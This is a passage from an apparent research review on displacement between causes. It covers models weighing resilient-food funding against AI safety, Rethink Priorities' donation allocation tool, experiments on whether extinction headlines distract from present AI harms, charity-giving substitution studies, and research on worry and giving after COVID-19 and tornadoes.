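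The AI side is the same in both versions, and Denkenberger and colleagues adapted it from earlier work by Cotton-Barratt and others. They estimated the existential risk from AI in two ways, which gave averages of about 4% and 8%. Weighting the first twice as heavily as the second gave a combined figure of about 5%. They assumed that about 500 people would be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. With logarithmic returns, the first extra researcher achieves about 1.4 times the average for the second 500. In the model, each recruit also brings in others, for a total of 2.3 researchers, and a career costs $6 million. If one multiplies the averages, funding one more career preserves about 0.001% of humanity's potential.

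### The first dollar and the last

The results depend heavily on how much the food programme has already received.

| Money for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, with under $1 million spent so far | 400 times as good as AI safety (98% confidence) | 100 times (99%) |
| The average dollar of the whole programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
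| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

The ratios compare average cost-effectiveness, and the confidence figures are the simulated probability that food is the better use of the money. Those figures depend on the model having the right structure, and Denkenberger and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the theory behind it matters more than uncertainty about any input.

With logarithmic returns, most of the 400-fold lead over AI safety comes from how little has already been spent, so the lead depends on which spending is counted. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have spent tens of millions of dollars developing mushrooms and gas-fed bacteria commercially. If $20 million of that did the same work as the programme, the next dollar would be only about 56 times as good as a dollar spent on AI safety, even if the programme as a whole achieved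 just as much. They reply that some very cheap steps remain undone, such as planning how to tell world leaders about these foods after a catastrophe.

As with areas A and B, food can lead at the margin without deserving more money overall. The same team compared AI safety with preparing for a collapse of electricity and industry in *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*. They were only 50% to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on those preparations would be more cost-effective than AI safety work, and concluded that AI safety was more important and should get more money in total.

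### Who chose the numbers

The food paper's four authors all have ties to research on resilient foods, though two have also published on AI safety. Denkenberger and Ross Tieman worked at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which coordinates this research and would be an obvious candidate for the money. ALLFED also ran the survey. It approached 32 researchers, and eight replied. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, and two were co-authors of the paper. On average, respondents thought that ALLFED had already prevented 4% of the long-term damage from a nuclear war on a budget of under $1 million, while Sandberg's figure was 0.4%.

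Denkenberger and colleagues disclose all this and say the survey probably favours food. They also published the model so others could change the inputs. Sandberg's version, which doesn't use the survey, still favours food, so the survey can't be the only reason for the result. But ALLFED's summary says that resilient foods "should be a top priority" and leaves out most of the paper's caution.

Their robustness test is weaker than it looks. They moved the food inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety came out ahead, which took three changes in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. But they did not vary the AI inputs, and they tested only the next dollar, where food started with a lead of 400 or 100. A lead of 6 or 4 would be much easier to overturn.

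### What has changed since 2022

The AI inputs are now out of date, since the newest AI system the paper mentions is GPT-3, from 2020. The estimate of AI risk was low even when the paper was published. Denkenberger and colleagues cite Ord for a total existential risk of about 1 in 6, but they attribute only about a quarter of it to AI, while Ord attributes more than half. Using Ord's 10% for AI would nearly halve food's lead.

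The expected date of advanced AI also matters, because Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the food programme stops being useful once advanced AI arrives. Many of the estimates Häggström described put its arrival less than ten years away. If food preparations are useful for only ten years, they lose about half their value in the survey version of the model and more than four-fifths in Sandberg's version.

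Growth in AI safety strengthens the case for work on food. The paper put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year, and spending is now many times that. If 1,000 people rather than 500 are working on the problem when dangerous systems arrive, each extra researcher achieves half as much. The nuclear inputs are also out of date. The paper came out on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the survey version counts only wars that start by mistake between Russia and the United States. A higher chance of war would further strengthen the case for food.

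A rough calculation with Ord's 10%, a ten-year limit and 1,000 researchers, and the nuclear figures unchanged, favours AI safety more than the original models do. In the survey version, the 100 millionth dollar for food falls from 6 times as good as a dollar for AI safety to about 3 times. In Sandberg's version it falls from 4 times to about 0.6 times, which puts AI safety ahead. The next dollar for food is still roughly 200 times as good in the survey version and 14 times as good in Sandberg's, so the changes cast doubt on funding the whole food programme but not on starting it.

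### Tools for building a portfolio

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation studying how to do the most good with limited money, has built more general tools. In 2023 it published a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model as part of a project on whether maximising expected value means putting existential risk above everything else. In May 2026 it launched a fund that divides donations among causes, and Donor Compass, a tool that lets donors run their own views through the same model. A public data viewer shows the estimates behind both.

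A user describes a worldview, a set of moral and practical assumptions that includes how much a year of disability or an animal's suffering counts compared with a year of human life, and how much weight to give effects in each of six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead. The user also chooses an attitude to risk and can adjust each fund's value for the effects of AI. A user who is undecided between worldviews gives each a probability and picks a method for combining them. But Rethink Priorities' estimates for each fund already include the numbers that matter most for choosing between existential risks, which are the chance of each catastrophe and how much a grant would reduce it.

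The tool accounts for diminishing returns by allocating money in instalments. Each instalment goes to the fund where it would do the most good, and that fund's score then drops before the next round. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* describes a donor who cares only about humans, gives some weight to the far future and doesn't mind risk. The donor's first $10 million all goes to Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund. Of $100 million, $60 million goes to Sentinel Bio and $40 million to a nuclear fund run by Longview Philanthropy.

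The result reverses if the donor distrusts the most optimistic outcomes. One setting gives simulated outcomes full weight up to the 97.5th percentile, reduces their weight to 1% by the 99th, and ignores them from the 99.9th. This change alone moves the whole $10 million from biosecurity to GiveWell, which funds global health work.

| Fund | Score when neutral about risk | Score when sceptical of the best outcomes |
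|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 11.2 × 10³⁰ | −0.52 × 10³⁰ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 11.1 × 10³⁰ | −0.52 × 10³⁰ |
| AI fund | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | −27.1 × 10³⁰ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The scores for the first three funds are so large because preventing extinction would save every future generation. Nearly all of that value comes from a few very good outcomes. Without those outcomes, the funds' work is slightly harmful on average, because some projects could increase the risk they are meant to reduce. GiveWell's results vary much less, so removing its best outcomes barely changes its score.

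The method for combining worldviews can matter as much as the worldviews themselves. Suppose the donor gives the sceptical view an 80% chance of being right and the neutral view 20%. If the donor splits the money between the views in those proportions, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. If the tool averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million, because a fifth of 11.2 × 10³⁰ is far more than the sceptical view subtracts. On these scores, Sentinel Bio would get everything as long as the neutral view had more than about a 4.4% chance. Rethink Priorities mixes several methods, and its own fund uses 14 worldviews, five of which give no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

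Rethink Priorities' comparisons between existential risks are less secure than its precise scores suggest. The biosecurity and nuclear funds' scores are within about 1% of each other, so a tiny change in either estimate could reverse their order. The organisation says in its *Methodology* that small changes in how it divides extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war can shift a large part of the money. It also says it is less confident in its split among catastrophic-risk funds than in its other splits.

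The model cut the value of work outside AI by 40%, in case advanced AI made that work pointless. This figure is close to a guess, as a staff member said he chose it after informally asking several people. Raising the cut to 90% didn't move much more money to AI, and it reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview, whose nuclear fund it recommends, though it says that Longview has no say in its analysis.

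### A tenfold change in one probability

Changing a single probability can greatly change the food model's results. If AI were ten times as likely to destroy humanity's potential, AI safety would be worth ten times as much, and the advantage of food work over it would shrink to a tenth. If nuclear war were ten times less likely, the effect would differ between versions, because smaller food shortages account for much of the value of food work only in the survey version.

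| | 100 millionth dollar, survey version | 100 millionth dollar, Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | food 6 times as good | food 4 times as good |
| AI catastrophe ten times as likely | 0.6 times | 0.4 times |
| Full-scale nuclear war a tenth as likely | about 3 times | about 0.4 times |

A tenfold increase would put AI risk at about 54%, which is higher than most people who worry about AI would estimate. But work on AI safety matches work on food at a risk of about 22% in Sandberg's version and about 33% in the survey version. Kwa's figure for many AI alignment researchers, roughly 30%, is between the two.

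The next dollar for food stays ahead of the next dollar for AI safety throughout, by at least ten to one. But a higher AI risk reduces how much food should get before the money goes to AI safety instead. If returns stay logarithmic, a tenfold rise in AI risk lowers that amount in the survey version from about $600 million to about $60 million. Two funders who disagree that much about AI risk could still agree to spend the first $60 million on food.

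### What a model can settle

People can use models like these to find out which of their disagreements matter. Someone who accepts the survey version has little reason to argue about the chance of nuclear war, since food would still come out ahead if that chance were ten times lower. It matters more whether a 10% harvest shortfall could reduce humanity's potential by 13%, because using Sandberg's answer instead would remove about half the programme's value. The chance of war matters a great deal to someone who accepts Sandberg's version.

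A simulation can't supply the probabilities, however many times it runs. The estimate for nuclear war draws on some history. Denkenberger and colleagues began with an earlier study of how false alarms could lead to war, which implied an average risk of about 2% a year, and cut it to under 0.8% because 47 years had passed without such a war. There is no similar record for advanced AI, or for how much of humanity's future a famine would destroy.

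These models also can't show whether money for one risk would come from another. Rethink Priorities says such effects are hard to model because there is little data on what other funders would have done. The food paper treats AI safety as the alternative use of the money, but it also suggests that humanitarian aid, which it puts at about $30 billion a year, could pay to prepare for smaller food shortages. That money would then come from other aid work rather than from AI safety.

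## Controlled experiments on concern and giving

Experiments can measure how much support for work on one risk reduces support for work on another, at least for individuals, whereas modelers have to assume it. A researcher can randomly assign people to read about one risk and then measure their concern about another, or make gifts to one charity cheaper and then measure gifts to another. Such experiments have tested whether news about extinction makes people worry less about AI's present harms, and whether increased giving to one ordinary charity reduces giving to others.

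### Reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people in three online surveys. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

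They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. In February they asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. They later suspected that this question about capability mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be. In May they therefore asked separately about likelihood (whether the harm would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did), and in June they asked about all three. Reading about existential risk changed the answers as follows:

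| Judgement | Survey | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
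| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false alarms on average, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

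The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and slightly more inclined to think that it could cause immediate harm. Treating points on the scale like dollars gives a displacement rate of −0.18/0.28, or about −0.64, for February and about −0.5 for June, although the June rise in concern about immediate harm could be due to chance. Perhaps alarming headlines of any kind make people warier of AI in general.

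The May result for impact suggests distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value is just above the usual significance threshold. They did not rate those harms as less likely, so they may have judged job losses or biased software less serious after comparing them with the end of humanity.

This effect did not reappear in June, when the larger sample gave a rise of 0.11 points. The unadjusted p-value for that rise, 0.45, implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which rules out a fall as large as May's but not one of up to about 0.2 points. The surveys also differed in their participants, half of whom were British in May, and in their design. In May each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while in June everyone rated all of them. June's result deserves more weight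 because one oddly worded statement would affect it less. But the simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, so a small effect remains possible.

Regardless of what they had read, people in the June survey thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd because extinction would be far worse than a wave of misinformation. This suggests that a ten-point scale can't capture a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi write in the article that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

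### Ratings without a budget

Participants in these surveys could give every risk a high score, so they didn't have to give up concern about one risk to express concern about another. Editors and regulators do have to leave things out, because they have limited space and staff. The control group also read nothing, whereas a newspaper that drops a story about extinction prints a different story, perhaps one about biased software. The finite-attention argument is mostly about what editors and regulators leave out, so these surveys hardly test it.

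The surveys also measured opinions after a single set of headlines. Months of coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. A change of half a point on a scale may also never affect a vote or a budget. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other social issues were and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those answers would come closer to measuring displacement and action, but the article's test of the distraction hypothesis uses only capability, likelihood and impact.

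Later work has mostly discussed this result without testing it further. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, a much longer exposure than five headlines. The survey asked how large they thought the existential risk from AI was and how much priority they gave to reducing it. It was not designed to show whether they became less worried about present harms.

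### Making people choose a message

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between messages about AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

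Messages about jobs did best, those about children did nearly as well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract ranks it last in every demographic group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people don't ignore every kind of catastrophe. The wording also matters because each theme had only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's average score, which would otherwise have been about zero.

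Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They take extinction from AI seriously but argue that campaigners should start with everyday harms, and the test supports that strategy. They attribute the weakness of extinction messages partly to people's reluctance to think about death, but concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI.

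A forced choice is zero-sum by design, because one message can be the most compelling only if the others aren't. The test therefore ranks messages but doesn't show whether hearing about extinction makes anyone less willing to sign a petition about jobs. The ranking still matters for opportunity cost, because a campaigner who uses an advertisement to warn about extinction may give up signatures that a message about jobs would have won, even if no reader becomes less worried about jobs. This assumes that people act on the message they pick in a survey, which is doubtful. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with political action.

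Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns on everyday harms will also help with catastrophic ones. For example, public anger over suicides linked to chatbots might lead to laws requiring independent audits and safety tests before release, which regulators could later apply to more dangerous systems. If so, work on present harms would increase work on extinction risk. They accept that such campaigns might instead lead only to parental controls, and they have not tested either outcome.

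### Dividing money between charities

Most experiments on giving start by handing participants some money, so researchers can see whether a larger gift to one charity reduces gifts to other charities or the amount the participant keeps. Schmitz (2021), in *Is Charitable Giving a Zero-Sum Game?*, used a donation game in which participants decided how much to give to real charities and how much to keep. He varied how many similar charities people could choose from, and in some cases added a matching grant to every gift to one randomly chosen charity.

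When more charities were available, each one received less, but people gave more in total. Schmitz calls this weak substitution. In an invented example, people give $4 when there is one charity and $3 to each when there are two. The second charity gains $3 and the first loses $1, so the displacement rate is 0.33.

Matching, by contrast, attracted no new giving when the number of charities was fixed. According to Gee and Meer, who summarise an earlier version of the study, people moved their gifts towards the matched charity and left their own totals unchanged. The displacement rate was therefore 1 if only the participants' money is counted, but it is lower if the match is included. If someone who gives $3 to each of two charities moves $1 to the one whose gifts a funder doubles, that charity receives $8 instead of $3, while the other loses $1. The rate is then 0.2, but the $4 that the funder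 paid could also have been used elsewhere.

Filiz-Ozbay and Uler (2018), in *Demand for Giving to Multiple Charities*, measured the tradeoff between giving to two causes more closely. They recruited 178 participants at two American universities and gave each one 100 tokens worth $10, which participants could keep or give to either cause. The experimenters always returned 50% of gifts to one cause as a rebate, but varied the rebate for the other from 10% to 90%, so giving that cause $1 cost between 10 and 90 cents. Participants decided how much to give at each of five rebate levels, and the experimenters carried out one of these decisions, picked at random.

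Some participants chose between a rescued animal and a homeless person, either as the only donor or with an anonymous partner who could give to the same two recipients. Others chose between toothpaste and toothbrushes for homeless people. In one version of the toothpaste experiment the recipients got only complete pairs, and anything left over was lost. In the other they could also get single items. The regression estimates imply these average changes when the rebate on the animal or the toothpaste rises from 10% to 90%:

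| Experiment | Participants | Gifts to the cause with the rising rebate | Gifts to the other cause | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and homeless person, one donor | 42 | +40 tokens | −15 tokens | 0.37 |
| Animal and homeless person, two donors | 40 | +42 tokens | −22 tokens | 0.53 |
| Toothpaste and toothbrushes, single items allowed | 48 | +26 tokens | −5 tokens | 0.21 |
| Toothpaste and toothbrushes, pairs only | 48 | +11 tokens | +2 tokens | −0.17 |

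The small rise in gifts of toothbrushes in the bottom row could be due to chance, and the evidence for the loss of 5 tokens is weak. The evidence for the losses to the homeless person is stronger, although Filiz-Ozbay and Uler detected them only when the rebate changed a lot. Total giving also rose in all four experiments, so the extra gifts came largely from tokens that participants would otherwise have kept.

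Part of the displacement came from the limit of 100 tokens. A participant who had already given away all 100 could give more to the animal only by giving less to the homeless person. Excluding participants who had reached this limit lowers the rate for a single donor from 0.37 to about 0.28. About 36% of the single donors cut their gifts to the homeless person as the animal's rebate rose, 48% left them unchanged, and the rest never gave to the homeless person. A charity that depends on donors who cut their gifts could lose much more than the average suggests.

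Filiz-Ozbay and Uler also looked at what the rebates cost, since whoever pays for them could give the money to the charities directly. Net of rebates, total donations fell as the rebate on one cause rose. But if the homeless shelter offers a 50% rebate, the animal shelter raises the most for itself, net of rebates, by offering roughly 50% to 70%, partly because it draws gifts away from the homeless shelter. Each charity can therefore have good reason to offer rebates that leave the two with less money in total. This would be less of a problem if direct gifts from a large funder led other donors to give less.

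### Why similar charities may compete more

In Filiz-Ozbay and Uler's model, a donor who keeps x dollars and gives a to one charity and b to another has satisfaction

U = x + h(a, b)

where h is the satisfaction from the two gifts together. The charities are substitutes if a larger a makes another dollar of b less satisfying, and complements if it makes that dollar more satisfying. A rebate on gifts to the first charity increases a, which reduces b if the charities are substitutes and increases it if they are complements.

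Two charities that both distribute bed nets are likely to be closer substitutes for each other than for a cancer charity, because a donor who has just given to one has already done much of what the other asks for, while the cancer charity appeals to a different wish. Some evidence for this comes from a 2012 experiment by David Reinstein, in which changes in the cost of giving to one charity affected gifts to others. Filiz-Ozbay and Uler report that he found substitution between charities with similar goals. His estimates of how gifts to one charity would change if giving to another became 10% cheaper ranged from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about 1%. Blood drives that offer a reward also take many donors from neighbouring drives, which ask for exactly the same thing.

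Two charities compete when a gift to one makes the donor feel that the other needs less from them, and similarity alone doesn't produce that feeling. Toothpaste and toothbrushes serve the same people for the same purpose, but the displacement rate was lowest there because each is more useful with the other. Gifts to help an animal and a homeless person did compete, though the two have little in common.

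This makes it hard to predict how donors would treat two existential risks. Someone who cared only about human survival should regard AI safety and pandemic prevention as complements, but when the risks are small, the effect is too weak for most donors to notice. Someone who gives for the satisfaction of helping to protect humanity might feel they had done their part after one gift, which would make the two causes substitutes. Filiz-Ozbay and Uler found signs of this second motive. People who cared only about how much the recipients got should have given less when a partner could also give, but people with partners gave about as much as people without them.

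### Results that disagree

Other experiments have found displacement rates from below zero to above 1. In an experiment by Haley Harwell and colleagues, a video advertisement for one charity reduced giving to the others by as much as it increased giving to that charity, a rate of 1. Justin Krieg and Anya Samek found that a bonus for contributing to one group project increased contributions to another. Luca Corazzini and colleagues studied projects that needed a minimum sum to go ahead, and found that total giving could fall as the number of projects grew. A new project can then reduce giving to the others by more than it receives, because donors who fail to coordinate leave several projects short of the minimum. Gee and Meer call the evidence on whether people have a fixed budget for giving "decidedly mixed".

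Larger studies outside the laboratory are more encouraging, but they could have missed losses to other causes. Jonathan Meer studied DonorsChoose, a website where people fund projects in American classrooms, and found that a matching grant brought more money to the matched project without a significant loss to others. A loss could be hard to detect, because if a project takes $100 from a thousand similar ones, each loses only 10 cents. FernUni Schweiz's *Nonprice differentiation in charitable fundraising* describes experiments with more than 300,000 potential donors to the International Committee of the Red Cross. Appeals that let people choose between several causes raised more than appeals for a single cause, with no sign of lower giving in later campaigns. But all the causes belonged to the Red Cross, so some of the extra money might otherwise have gone to other charities.

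Giving more today does not usually seem to reduce later giving. Gee and Meer find this in most of the studies they review, including one in which people who first gave because of a lottery later gave more when there was no lottery. Time and money may compete more directly, since people in laboratory experiments tend to give less of one when they give more of the other. This matters for fields that ask the same supporters for both.

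### From individuals to risk areas

Concern for one cause seems less likely than giving to come at the expense of another. People who read about extinction did not reliably become less worried about immediate harms, whereas many people who gave more to an animal gave less to a homeless person. A likely reason is that participants could report more worry about one problem without reporting less about another, but had only $10 to divide. Someone worried about both AI and pandemics may therefore still pay for work on only one.

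None of the giving experiments asked people to choose between two existential risks, and their displacement rates depend on the options available. Participants could give more to the animal only by taking money from the homeless person or from themselves. A real donor who gives more to AI safety could cut a gift to an opera house instead. But someone who divides a fixed sum between only AI safety and pandemic prevention would have to give less to one to give more to the other, like the participants who had run out of tokens.

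A more direct experiment would let people divide their own money among an AI safety fund, a pandemic fund, several ordinary charities and themselves, and would match gifts to AI safety for half the participants, chosen at random. Comparing the two halves would show how much of AI safety's gain came from pandemic prevention, but the experiment would miss gifts made elsewhere or in later years. Gee and Meer describe an ideal study that would include those gifts, though they consider it impossible to run. It would vary the incentives at random and record everything people give over their lives, including volunteering and help within the family. Even that study would cover only individual givers, and a pandemic laboratory may lose far more money when one foundation changes its budget than when a thousand small donors give elsewhere.

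## What happened to worry and donations when a new disaster struck

Economists and psychologists treat disasters as natural experiments because a tornado or a new virus arrives regardless of which charities people supported beforehand. When a disaster raises concern or giving for one cause, researchers can see what happens to concern and giving for others. Participants in a laboratory donation game divide $10 in an afternoon, whereas after a real disaster people give their own money over several months and can take it from any other charity or from their savings.

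These studies need a comparison to show what would have happened without the disaster. Tornadoes provide a good one because they hit some places and miss others. COVID-19 reached almost everyone within a few months, so most studies of its effects compare the same people before and after, and can't easily separate the pandemic's effects from those of everything else that changed over the same period.

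### Finite worry and finite attention

The finite pool of worry hypothesis holds that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they become less worried about others. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The 2008 recession seemed to support it. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Weber and Lorraine Whitmarsh each found that the recession had displaced concern about climate change, with more people doubting that the problem was real or serious.

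Under the rival hypothesis, a finite pool of attention, people who give more attention to one threat give less to others but may stay just as worried about them. A father whose child is in hospital may not think about his mortgage all week, but he is as worried about it as ever if the bank calls.

Worry could also spread from one threat to another, which psychologists call affect generalisation. The displacement rate for worry would then be negative, as it seemed to be when people read alarming headlines about AI.

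### Climate concern during the pandemic

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and surveyed 1,858 of them again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, ratings of how serious it was for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. People also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. All these changes were tiny, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

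The survey also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% climate change, but for the world as a whole, climate change led by 55% to 33%. Asking about the future probably favours climate change, since people expect pandemics to end.

Attention changed far more. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK, and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year to February 2020 to 0.064% over the next six months. The share was lower in every month of the later period than in any month of the earlier one. Covid tweets can't explain much of this fall just by adding to the total number of tweets. Tweets containing "covid" were about 1.5% of the total, and if all of them were additional, they would have lowered the climate share only from 0.145% to 0.143%.

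The survey had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic. School climate strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires all made news between its two rounds, and they might have raised concern enough to hide a fall caused by COVID-19. Evensen and colleagues found no significant link between having heard of these events and a change in how serious people thought climate change was, which makes this less likely. A bigger limitation is that they asked more about beliefs than feelings, and people can worry less about a problem while still believing it is serious.

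Beiser-McGrath (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, also using data that followed the same people in the UK over time. The British surveys therefore don't settle the question, even for Britain.

In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) tested whether worry about the virus displaced worry about climate change. They used surveys of 7,998 Norwegians from January 2020, before anyone had detected the virus in Norway, and January 2021, during a wave of infection. Worry about climate change fell slightly, mainly among people born before 1980. If worry about the virus had caused the decline, the people most afraid of infection should have lost the most worry about climate change, but Gregersen and colleagues found no such correlation.

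This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but people worried about more than infection that year. A hotel worker who had lost her job might have worried less about the climate as a result, even if she wasn't afraid of catching the virus.

Weber worked on the broadest test, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023). The researchers surveyed people in the United States, Italy and China about their attention to various threats and their worry about them, and measured attention on Twitter and in the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased but worry about climate change did not. A large sample of Americans, followed over time, confirmed this. An early poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes the same pattern for terrorism,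 which is much less related to a virus than climate change is.

Worry about COVID-19 and worry about climate change tended to go together. Some people saw the two as related, but Sisco and colleagues found that this didn't fully explain the link. The link may not be evidence of crowding in, because anxious people tend to worry about everything. An anxious person would worry more than a calm one about both threats even if each person's pool of worry were strictly limited.

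### Calmer tweets

The political scientist Oleg Smirnov found support on Twitter for the finite pool of worry. He and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found less fear and anger in tweets about climate change when the pandemic was bad, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. The larger follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covers nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022. It scores the emotion in each tweet with three standard word lists and compares the scores with the pandemic's severity each day. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions declined when COVID-19 surged, even after adjustments for media coverage of climate change, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 presidential election. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

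These results are compatible with the surveys, because survey respondents are prompted to think about climate change before they say how worried they are, while people tweet about what they were already thinking about. If the pandemic makes people think about the climate less often but doesn't change how they feel when they do, worry will stay steady in surveys while people express it less often on Twitter.

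That explains why there were fewer climate tweets, but not why the remaining ones were calmer. The mix of people and organisations writing them may have changed. Imagine 100 climate tweets, 60 from members of the public and 40 from companies and other organisations. Half of the public's tweets express fear, but only a tenth of the organisations' do, so 34 of the 100 are fearful. If the pandemic halves the number of tweets from the public and nothing else changes, 19 of the remaining 70 are fearful. The proportion has dropped from 34% to 27%, although nobody has become less worried about the climate.

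People may also have felt less afraid for a few weeks at a time, and surveys a year apart may have missed it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the British survey of June 2020 took place in the year when the link on Twitter was strongest. The loss of attention is better established than a drop in worry, since it appears in both kinds of data. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence on worry mixed, and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

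### Why lost attention can matter without lost worry

Attention may matter more than worry for policy, because governments have to decide what to deal with first. A minister choosing which bill to bring forward hears from journalists, campaigners and constituents, and in the spring of 2020 nearly all of them wanted to talk about COVID-19. A poll showing that voters still considered climate change serious would have done little to get it onto the agenda. Lampard, Graham and Jarvis (2024), in *Did Increased Media Coverage of Climate Change and the COVID19 Pandemic*, make the same distinction between concern about an issue and its salience, meaning how prominent it is in people's minds.

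If people stay worried, though, the damage from lost attention is easier to repair, because campaigners don't have to persuade them again that the problem is serious. The main harm is then delay, which matters most when someone could build a dangerous technology in the meantime.

Climate change may also be unusually hard to displace as a concern. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the 2008 recession, because beliefs become more stable as people grow familiar with a subject. If they are right, a new crisis might reduce concern about engineered pathogens or advanced AI more than concern about climate change, since most people have thought much less about those risks. The COVID-19 studies don't test this.

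### Giving after deadly tornadoes

People can report worry in a survey without giving anything up, so donations are a harder test. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) examined giving after the 327 fatal tornadoes in the United States between 2002 and 2017. They measured it using the charitable deductions claimed on tax returns, totalled by ZIP Code. Only about 30% of American households itemised deductions in those years, but their gifts made up about 84% of the money individuals donated.

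Deryugina and Marx concentrated on people who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path. People closer to it might have lost their homes or income, or helped in ways that tax returns don't record. In simplified form, their equation was

IHS(donations) = β₁ × IHS(deaths within 20 miles) + β₂ × IHS(deaths elsewhere in the state) + controls

where IHS, the inverse hyperbolic sine, works much like a logarithm but can handle zeros, which are common because most places have no tornado deaths in most years. The controls allow for permanent differences between places, and for trends over time. The coefficient of interest, β₂, was 0.0028, so 1% more deaths elsewhere in the state raised donations by about 0.0028%.

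That small percentage is a share of everything people gave to every cause, so it amounts to $2.21 million in additional giving for each additional death. Each additional death was also associated with about eight more injuries and $18.5 million more in property damage. The number of deaths therefore serves as a measure of how destructive the tornado was, and people weren't responding only to the deaths.

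The standard error is $1.09 million, which gives a 95% range of roughly $70,000 to $4.3 million. Total giving probably rose, but by a very uncertain amount. An increase in the total rules out a displacement rate of 1, but it doesn't show that the rate was zero. For example, if donors had given $3 million to the victims and cut their other gifts by $800,000, the total would still have risen by $2.2 million.

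Deryugina and Marx looked for such cuts in the tax filings of charities. Charities near the tornado received about $740,000 more per death. Charities in the places where the extra donors lived showed no loss, and their estimated change was slightly positive but could easily be due to chance. In a working paper from May 2020, Deryugina and Marx could reject a displacement rate above 0.16 for these charities. This upper limit deserves some caution, because the August 2020 version nearly doubles the estimated rise in giving and doesn't repeat the limit in its abstract or results.

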